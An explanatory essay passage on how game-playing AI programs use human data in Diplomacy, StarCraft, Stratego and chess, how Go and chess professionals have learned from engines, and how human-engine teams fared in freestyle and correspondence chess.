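Starting from human games isn't enough if self-play then changes the conventions. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a penalty that stayed in place throughout training. They first trained a network to imitate human players. During planning, the program then chose its move probabilities to maximise

value - λ × D(π‖τ)

The value is the expected score, π is the program's move probabilities, and τ is the imitation network's move probabilities. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/τ), which is zero when π and τ are equal and grows as the program gives more probability to moves that people rarely play. λ is the weight of the penalty.

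If the expected scores are fixed, the best solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ × e^(value/λ). Suppose people play move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B.

| λ | Probability of playing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 97% |

The program mostly copies people when λ is large. When λ is small, it plays the better move nearly every time, but it still needs a larger advantage to choose a move that people almost never make.

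The resulting program, Diplodocus, plans as if the other players had a range of λ values, so some stay close to typical human play and others mostly choose the best move. Diplodocus itself uses a very small λ after the first turn, so it looks for strong moves in games where the others behave roughly like people.

In games against a mix of other programs, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 28 and 29 percent. A program that started from human games but trained without the penalty averaged 15 percent, and its moves became less like human play during training.

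Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent over 50 games each, while DORA averaged 13 percent. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating, and DORA ranked 32nd.

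The standard error was about 4 percentage points for each version of Diplodocus, so the paper doesn't claim that the program is better than the best people. The tournament also doesn't show that this penalty is necessary. A simpler program, trained to play the best response to the imitation network, averaged 23 percent, which is too close to Diplodocus's results to show which program is better. Both approaches rely on a model of human play, and both did much better than DORA.

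### StarCraft II: finding strategies at all

Records of human games can also help a program in a two-player zero-sum game if it would otherwise never discover good strategies. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the program has learned to fly them. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce the long series of correct actions that would show the value of aircraft.

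DeepMind used human games to train AlphaStar in three ways. It started the agent as a network trained to imitate human players, penalized it for moving away from that network, and in some training games rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. DeepMind tested these methods in a simplified setup with one map and one of the game's three races.

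| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Further training, starting from the imitation network | 1020 |
| With the penalty added | 1400 |
| With human strategies added | 1540 |

A program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the game's own "very easy" opponent is rated 418. Without human games, AlphaStar hardly learned to play. The full version, trained for 44 days, ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the official servers.

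The StarCraft penalty resembles the one in Diplodocus but has a different purpose. It keeps the program trying strategies that it might otherwise abandon too early, while the penalty in Diplomacy keeps the program compatible with people. Better exploration methods could make human games unnecessary for StarCraft's purpose, since an equilibrium strategy would be safe however the program found it.

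DORA had already faced a similar difficulty in two-player Diplomacy, where a player can have more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. Bakhtin and colleagues started from promising actions and changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, which finds good combinations far more often than random sampling does. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for another real-time strategy game with wins and losses as its only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This shows that real-time play and hidden information don't by themselves make human games necessary. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, so the result doesn't settle whether AlphaStar could have managed without them.

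### Stratego and poker

Stratego is a harder test of hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, while Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play. DeepNash ranked third on the online platform Gravon, according to Zhang and colleagues.

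*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result with Ataraxos, a Stratego program that also started from scratch and cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him.

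Ataraxos estimates the opponent's hidden pieces with a network trained on its own games. People may arrange their pieces differently, which would make those estimates less accurate. But in a two-player zero-sum game, a program close to equilibrium loses little from this inaccuracy, because its strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's habits.

Poker programs have also become superhuman through self-play, including at six-player poker. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover six players, but Bakhtin and colleagues describe the six-player game as highly adversarial, so there are few conventions for a program to get wrong.

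The techniques behind Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi. However, research on Hanabi mostly measures how well programs play with partners they trained with, so these records are weak evidence of how well the programs play with people.

### Programs that predict people

Some chess programs are meant to play like people, for example as practice opponents, teaching tools or simulated teammates. Such a program makes a mistake when it plays a stronger move than a person would have played.

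The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move that the human player made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games by players in one rating range. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later compared Maia with its successors on the same 884,049 positions.

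| Program | Accuracy in the 2020 tests, at its best rating range | Accuracy in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version tested | 41.1% | – |
| Leela Chess Zero, best version tested | 46.0% | – |
| Maia | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | – | 52.0% |
| Allie | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | – | 57.1% |

No program could predict human moves with 100 percent accuracy, because players at the same level choose different moves in the same position. If 60 percent of them choose the most popular move, even a perfect model of those players can predict the move in that position only 60 percent of the time.

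Weakening a chess engine doesn't make it play like a weaker human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish to 15 search depths, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest versions predicted best. Each Maia network, however, was trained on games by players of one skill level and was most accurate for players at or near that level. The Maia networks were also nearly always better than Leela at predicting blunders.

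Search makes engines much stronger, but it lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The players' clocks and the earlier moves of the game hardly matter for finding the best move, but they can help predict what a person will play, because people follow plans and make different choices when they are short of time. *Otter* (2026) uses both and predicts 55.2 percent of moves on its own test data, compared with 47.6 percent for a version given only the position.

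The Chessformer study separates the effect of the data from that of the network design. Monroe and colleagues trained the same basic design on human games to make Maia-3, which models human play, and on Leela's self-play games to make an engine network, which made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The design served both purposes, but each needed its own kind of data.

Maia-3 could generate any number of human-looking games, but training a successor on them would add no new information about people. The rules can't correct such a model's errors as they do an engine's, because its predictions can only be checked against what people actually play.

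Predicting a particular player's moves requires that player's own games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting Maia to a single player raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this required at least 5,000 of the player's games, and adapting it with about 1,000 didn't help. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. Accuracy is also a limited measure of style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), adapting Maia-2 to individual players improved accuracy by an average of only 0.5 percent.

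In Go, DeepMind's 2017 comparison had also found that the network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the much stronger self-play network did. In 2024, David Wu introduced a separate human-style network for KataGo. *Matilda* uses this network for experiments in Go and explains that it predicts moves according to the player's strength and the era of the game. The era matters because professionals change how they play, so a network trained only on old games would gradually become worse at predicting today's players.

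## What human players have learned from the programs

AlphaGo was first trained on human games, but within two years of its win over Lee Sedol, professional Go players were studying the games and evaluations of Go programs. Chess players had come to learn from engines more gradually, during the 1990s, as the engines on home computers reached their level.

### How players study with an engine

Choi, Kang and colleagues explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023) that Go professionals used to learn from books, old games and group discussions, and generally had no numerical measure of how good a move was. An engine now shows several candidate moves in any position, each with an estimated chance of winning. If the player tries a different move, the engine shows the best replies to it.

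When a player reviews a lost game, a Go engine can show her that her 34th move left her with a 45 percent chance of winning, when another move would have kept her at 53 percent. She can play out both lines on the screen to look for the reason, but the engine doesn't explain it. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* argues that good teachers therefore still have a lot to offer. It was responding to a report that demand for professional teaching games and private lessons had plummeted.

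Players also use programs to prepare openings. In a 2019 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said he had used a program since 2017 to check its suggestions, review positions and predict his opponents' early moves. Lee Sedol said at a public talk in September 2026, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News, that professionals used to rest or read game records on the day before a match, but now practise against programs until shortly before it starts.

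### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

To measure the effect on play, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves:

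quality = 100 - (chance after KataGo's move - chance after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the human's gives 49 percent, the human's move loses 3 points and scores 97 out of 100. The average quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and the first superhuman programs became public.

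The team also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If a game follows an earlier one for nine moves and departs from it on the tenth, its novelty index is 50. The index tends to fall over time because a growing database contains more sequences. After AlphaGo it rose sharply, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier.

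Before AlphaGo, moves that left known sequences scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the move number. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so new moves scored only 0.09 points lower. Shin, Kim and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

### Watching AlphaGo and using Leela Zero

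*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) suggests that professional Go players learned very little from watching a strong program play. The study compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the choices of the open-source program Leela Zero. The gap between them barely shrank in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it shrank markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017. AlphaGo's games had shown only the moves it played, while Leela Zero also showed the alternatives, their estimated chances of winning and the expected continuations.

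Players doing compulsory military service in South Korea provided a comparison group because they had little access to the programs. Their gap to Leela Zero stayed roughly flat while that of other players shrank. But conscripts were also limited to one tournament a month and had little time to study, so the comparison supports the idea that access to the programs mattered but doesn't show how much.

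### How much of the gain is memorised openings

A professional could score better on these measures by memorising the engine's favourite openings. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had become new, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
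- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Those replies improved too.
- They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's win. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The researchers concluded that memorisation can't be the only explanation. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that the results suggest people will build on the programs' discoveries.

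A competitive Go player disagrees in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that Go players memorise local sequences, mostly in the corners, and rarely memorise whole-board positions. These sequences hardly affect each other early in the game. In an example from the player's own practice, move 7 led to a position not found in a database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both sides had played only moves they had memorised in their local context.

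This is a serious problem for the second and third tests. A board can be new as a whole even though each of its corners is familiar. An opponent who departs from KataGo's first choice may also have picked one of ten or so nearly equal moves, and a well-prepared player knows the replies to those too. The first and fourth tests are weaker for the same reason, since a player may have memorised the engine's second or third choice. The fifth test depends on whole-board sequences, so it would miss a familiar corner sequence in a new combination.

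The 2021 study found gains in each player's first 50 moves. It counted the two players' moves separately, so the gains cover roughly the first 100 moves of the game. The critic therefore goes too far in claiming that players have improved only up to move 60. A footnote in the 2023 paper gives the same limit, citing the 2021 study. Memorised corner sequences are a less convincing explanation for the gains in moves 61 to 100, when the local fights have started to affect each other.

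The 2021 study found no improvement beyond that point, which is the critic's best evidence. But the measure is less sensitive there, because a player whose chance of winning has already fallen to 10 percent can't lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the move. Measuring mistakes in points of territory would avoid this problem, and KataGo can already estimate the score. Researchers could test the memorisation explanation directly by checking whether each local pattern, rather than the whole board, had appeared before.

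For now it seems likely that memorised local sequences account for a large part of the measured gain, and better judgment in the early middle game for some of the rest. Memorised sequences can still be useful, as when Shin Jin-seo used one in his first handicap win over KataGo.

### Which players gained most

Choi and colleagues examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when a strong version of the program Leela became public, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the move Leela Zero rated best. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. Players made fewer large errors, and their worst mistakes became smaller.

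Professionals under 27, the median age, improved 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The two groups had played about equally well before the release. Choi and colleagues had no records of who used the programs, so they treated age as a proxy for use. Since many older players used them too, the comparison probably understates the effect of studying with a program.

The younger group's extra gain was largest for exact matches with the program's first choice, at 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for matches with any of its top five. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that players learned from the programs, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. Players at every skill level improved, and the less skilled professionals gained more.

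The timing of the improvement is harder to interpret because players received new games to copy and a new analysis tool at almost the same time. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online only a month before Leela's update.

### Chess computers as replacement opponents

A program doesn't need to be superhuman to help people improve. The first commercial chess computers, which appeared in 1977, were too weak to be much use to top players. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) compared Western European players, who could buy the computers from that year, with Soviet players, who had no comparable access until 1989.

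*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) cites Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that West German players improved more during the 1980s than Soviet players did. Choi and colleagues add that the benefit went to players who started out weaker and had few chances to train. For them, the computer replaced unavailable human opponents. Computers alone don't explain the gap between the two countries, which differed in many other ways, including how easily players could find strong opponents.

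Access to computers and the internet may also have helped players far from the traditional centres of chess. Bilalić and colleagues cite Magnus Carlsen as an example, since Norway had little chess history before him. They also point to the record for the youngest grandmaster, which Bobby Fischer set in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months and held until 1991. By 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months.

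Among the best chess players, the effect looks much more gradual than in Go. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. Half the moves were played by each year's 20 best players overall, 20 best under 20 and 20 best over 65, and the other half by their opponents. The quality of play mostly rose steadily. Only the juniors improved suddenly, in the late 1990s, and the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no clear effect on the best players.

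Chess professionals had already studied with strong engines for about two decades when neural networks arrived, while Go professionals went from no useful program to a superhuman one within about a year. The studies also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves, which players at this level know by heart, while the main Go studies looked only at the opening. If the newest engines mainly changed opening preparation, the chess study would have missed part of their effect.

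### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In these studies, players had to work out for themselves why the engine chose a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's chess network that people don't use, and then teach people those ideas.

When the network evaluates a position, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. The team represented a concept as a list of weights on these activations, and found concepts as follows:

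1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions where the two chose different moves. An idea that matters there was probably learned late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected.
3. They looked for weights v that score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines. Among the possible solutions, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which usually involves only a few units.

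If one unit stays near 0.8 along the chosen line and near 0.3 along the rejected one, a concept that puts its weight on that unit separates the two lines. Many such concepts are useless because they fit only one position or describe something every player knows, so the team applied two filters.

The first filter was whether a concept could be taught. The team found more positions that fit each concept. For the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

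The second filter was novelty. The team tried to rebuild each concept from patterns of activation that occur in grandmaster games, and again from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error using human games - error using AlphaZero's games

A concept with errors of 0.30 and 0.20 has a novelty score of 0.10. The team kept only concepts whose score was positive regardless of how many patterns the team used, which removed another 27.1 percent. Out of 1,000 candidates, the two filters would leave about 17. A concept with a high score is rare in the sampled human games, but some grandmasters may still know it.

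In one example, AlphaZero develops a bishop to g5, two squares further along the diagonal than the obvious choice, e3. This provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

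| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it shouldn't carry more weight than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

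The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for strange moves, regardless of the concept the solutions illustrated. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. In the experiment with the student network, they controlled for general learning by training it on random positions. They could have added a similar control for people by showing some grandmasters solutions from unrelated concepts. The study did not test whether the participants retained the ideas or won more games with them.

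### When the advice is too hard to use

World champions can follow a long plan once they have seen it. For weaker players, an engine's evaluation may describe an advantage they can't hold on to. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how often this happens, using a simple model of the chance of finding the best move:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-gap/s))

The gap is the difference in value between the two best moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and s describes how coarse the player's judgment is. Barthelemy set s at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. Multiplying the chances of finding each move in a line gives the chance of finding the whole line, including the opponent's replies. The table applies the formula to an invented line of eight half-moves, four by each side, in which the best move is always half a pawn better than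 the second best.

| Player | Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding all eight | Difficulty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 2% | 5.5 |
| Intermediate | 73% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Expert | 99% | 95% | 0.1 |

The last column gives the entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance of finding the whole line. Barthelemy treats anything above 4 bits as too much for most people. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the average for beginners stayed between 6 and 7 bits. Experts mostly had trouble in balanced positions, where the evaluation favored either side by less than a pawn, but these made up 64 percent of the total.

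Barthelemy calculated these results by applying assumed skill levels to elite games. Beginners reach different positions, and he didn't test whether engine advice helped real beginners. Still, a beginner may do better with a simple move that the engine rates at +0.4 than with one rated at +0.8 that requires four exact follow-ups, and the usual display doesn't show this. The finding doesn't conflict with the larger gains of less skilled players in Choi's study, since even the less skilled players in that study were professionals.

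### Style and imitation

Players now depart from the old sequences earlier, but many of them turn to the moves that programs prefer. Brinkmann and colleagues note in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) that human Go moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. A move that appears in no earlier record of human games can therefore be a program's standard choice.

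Programs can widen the range of openings. Nordic Go Dojo mentions research showing that some unusual openings are surprisingly viable. One of the strongest programs on a computer Go server plays an eccentric opening called the Black Hole. In chess, Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

Shin Jin-seo described a similar change at an event in Seoul on 29 April 2026, according to Asia Today's *‘알파고 10년’, 기술과 인간의 경계*. He said he used to be a fighting player, and tried to become more like the programs after seeing how they play purely to win. He thinks imitating them is good up to a point, but players shouldn't give up their own style to do it.

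In his talk that September, Lee said that someone who understands about three out of ten of a program's moves can be a top-ranked player. He thought that players who had studied the programs for years now understood them much better and had begun to play a human kind of Go again. He also called the difference in strength between himself and Shin "heaven and earth", and said he would now need a handicap against him. Lee retired in 2019, so his decline may explain part of that gap.

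Better human play doesn't make people useful again for training or correcting the engines. None of these studies trained an engine on the newer human games or let a professional overrule one. After the improvement that Choi and colleagues measured, professionals still lost about 1.7 percentage points of win probability per move in the opening. Over 15 moves against an opponent that made no mistakes, losses of that size would reduce a 50 percent chance of winning to about 24 percent.

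As players adopt the engines' moves, their games contain fewer moves that engines haven't already found. An engine could learn most from good moves that it wrongly rejects, such as those that save a ring-shaped group in Go. Players who study with that engine will rarely learn such moves from it, because it marks them as mistakes.

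## Human-engine teams in chess

The players in those studies learned from engines and then played alone. Since 1998, some chess tournaments have let people consult an engine during the game and decide whether to follow it. These tournaments are the obvious source of evidence on the partner threshold, the point at which a human partner no longer improves the engine's play. But most of the games were between two teams, so the results are weak evidence of how either team would have done against its own engine.

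### From León to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov came up with the format, which he called advanced chess, after losing to Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the games they could also search a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León event in each of the next three years.

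Freestyle chess dropped nearly all the restrictions. Entrants could use any engines, computers, books and human helpers they liked, or let an engine play by itself, so teams and unaided engines could meet in the same event. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was developing the chess machine Hydra, sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on the internet between 2005 and 2008.

### The 2005 tournament

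Many people expected Hydra to win the first Freestyle tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that a 16-processor version played the main stage without human help and scored 3.5 points out of 8. A 32-processor version, with some human intervention, scored 4. Its developers had installed it two days before the event and had not fully tested it. An unknown entry called ZackS won the stage with 6.5 points, after winning the qualifier with 6 out of 7.

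ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using computers, and concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. The only unaided engine left, Dieb Fritz, lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine. In one game the engine let its central pawns get stuck on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which restricted the bishop's movement. Kosyrev won in the endgame 30 moves later.

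A few days after that verdict, ZackS won the tournament. The team turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with United States ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5–1.5 in the final. They used three ordinary computers and had no help from titled players.

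### What the two amateurs did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). In each position they picked a few candidate moves, usually three at most, based on their own experience or on matching engine recommendations. They split up these moves to analyse separately. When either player found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

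The pair's experience with the engines gave them some basis for choosing a move when Shredder and Fritz disagreed. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server, and the pair thought they knew how each engine judged particular kinds of position. Limiting the candidate moves also let the computers search those few more deeply.

The pair did much of their work for the third game of the final before play began. Dobrov had got the better of the opening in the first game, so they switched to another line, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 they chose the more common of two moves, hoping that Dobrov would reply with the main line without stopping to think, and he did. On move 16, in a position described in opening books as fine for Black, they played an idea that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game. By then they had about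 62 minutes left and Dobrov had 54.

On move 23 they rejected nearly every engine's first choice and played a queen move instead, because that move forced Dobrov to misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won the game, which decided the match because the other three games of the final were draws.

### Kasparov's claim about process

*AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the general lesson Kasparov drew from the event. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

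ZackS's results show that weak chess players could run a very strong team. The pair scored 12.5 out of 15 in the first two stages, which is hard to attribute to luck. The final is much weaker evidence because a single game decided it.

The comparison with a strong computer alone is even weaker. Hydra's unaided version played only eight games in the main stage. If about 40 percent of such games are drawn, two standard errors on eight games come to 27 percentage points, so Hydra's 44 percent score is compatible with a true average from about 16 to 71 percent. The partner threshold also requires a different comparison, between ZackS and Shredder or Fritz running on ZackS's own three computers, and nobody arranged such a match.

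Nobody measured the "process" in Kasparov's formula. ZackS differed from the grandmasters' teams in preparation, experience with engines, equipment and how the partners divided the work. Kasparov's term covers all of these, and any of them could have made the difference.

### Unaided engines in the later tournaments

Unaided engines did better once the 2005 event was over.

| Tournament | Winner | How unaided engines did |
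|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | ZackS | Hydra went out in the main stage, Dieb Fritz in the quarter-finals |
| Second, 2006 | Zor_champ, the Hydra team | Vvarkey won the main stage, Rybka came third in the final |
| Third, 2006 | Team of Vasik Rajlich, the author of Rybka | Intagrand shared first place in the main stage |
| Sixth, 2007 | Rajlich's team | Mission Control won the main stage and came sixth of ten in the final |

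Engines did best in the second tournament. Vvarkey scored 7.5 out of 8 in the main stage, a point more than ZackS scored the year before, and half of the eight finalists were unaided engines. The games were also faster, with 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds a move, compared with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds in the first tournament. The organisers returned to the slower pace for the third tournament to relieve the time pressure on the teams, according to ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*. The human players apparently needed the extra time to contribute.

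That tournament also allowed a nearly direct comparison between a human-engine team and the engine alone. Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rajlich and his engine Rybka finished second as a team, one place ahead of Rybka playing unassisted. A one-place difference in one final is very little evidence, and Rajlich, as Rybka's author, may have had a better version of the engine or a better computer.

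Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who also competed in these events, described how a team called Flyingfatman beat Mission Control in the first round of the 2007 final. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running Rybka, had won the main stage on its own. The team steered it into a sharp opening line and on move 21 played a fairly new idea outside the engine's opening book. The engine kept playing quickly when the position required a long search. On move 24 the team played a bishop move that relied on a sacrifice six moves later, which the engine's search had not yet reached. By the time it did, the engine's position was hopeless, and it resigned on move 26.

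Here the people contributed by choosing a position that was dangerous for the engine and by spending their time on the right move. But Mission Control scored 4 out of 9 in the final, with six draws. Klosterfrau, which tied for second place, had human help in only two of its nine games. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, attributed its result to a strong opening book and an opponent who lost on time.

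Nickel's report also included a rating list for freestyle entrants. ZackS was 33rd, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. Rajlich's team had 2740 after 62 games. The engine player Vvarkey ranked first with 2754, but it had played only 15 games, so its rating could easily have been off by 100 points. The list doesn't establish that unaided engines had caught up by 2007, but it doesn't support a large advantage for the teams either.

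By 2017, engines had overtaken human-engine teams in at least one major event. An unaided engine won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team with a human in it came third.

### Does ordinary chess skill help in a team?

The 2005 result suggested that people could do well in human-engine teams without being good chess players. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this on a larger scale. It identified 112 rated players who had taken part in team or engine tournaments up to 2017, and compared their results in those tournaments with their results in ordinary chess. In the engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the engines beforehand but didn't intervene in the games.

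| | Ordinary games | Team games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Change in the chance of winning when a player's own rating is 183 points higher | +22 percentage points | None detected | None detected |

In ordinary chess, 183 extra rating points also cut the chance of losing by about 16 percentage points. In team games the effect was around 2 percentage points, which Krakowski and colleagues call negligible. The rating of a player's engine also had no detectable effect on results, probably because most entrants had access to similarly strong engines.

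Players whose earlier record in team tournaments was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game. Those who had used a larger number of different engines also lost less often. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, which is good club level.

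Many strong players left team tournaments, where the average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Their departure might explain the main findings, but those findings also held in 2005 to 2008, before most of the decline.

Handling engines seems to be a skill of its own, to which ordinary chess ability contributes little. The study can't show that people with this skill make the engine stronger. Suppose an engine plays at 3,200 on its own, and a careless operator lowers the team to 3,100 by overruling it often. A disciplined operator who leaves the engine alone stays at 3,200 and wins more games, year after year, without ever improving on the engine. Differences in computing power could produce the same pattern, since the analysis accounted for the engine's rating but not for the machine it ran on. Telling these explanations apart would require games between the teams and the engines,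 but the study covers separate tournaments for each format.

### Correspondence chess

If people need time to contribute, correspondence chess should suit them best. Players have days or weeks per move, and a game often takes more than a year. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so a player can leave several computers analyzing one position overnight and return to it the next day.

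Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022, thinks the time when people could make a clear difference in correspondence chess is ending. In Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses (+12). Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with +9. When he later checked his games from those years with modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them.

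Engines then became strong enough to prevent most such mistakes, but for a while Edwards could still win by out-researching his opponents. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, they reached a position from a well-known opening book. The book recommended castling, and engines of the time rated it highly because White would be a pawn ahead in the resulting endgame, but that endgame was a draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move instead, which led to a different endgame that he could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to show that it was winning.

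Edwards prepared another new move for a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion. The move seems to lose a piece at first glance and in a short search, but a bishop sacrifice four moves later shows that it works. He describes the idea as human-inspired and computer-confirmed. He supplied a move that the engine would have discarded early, and the engine checked it. Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played something else.

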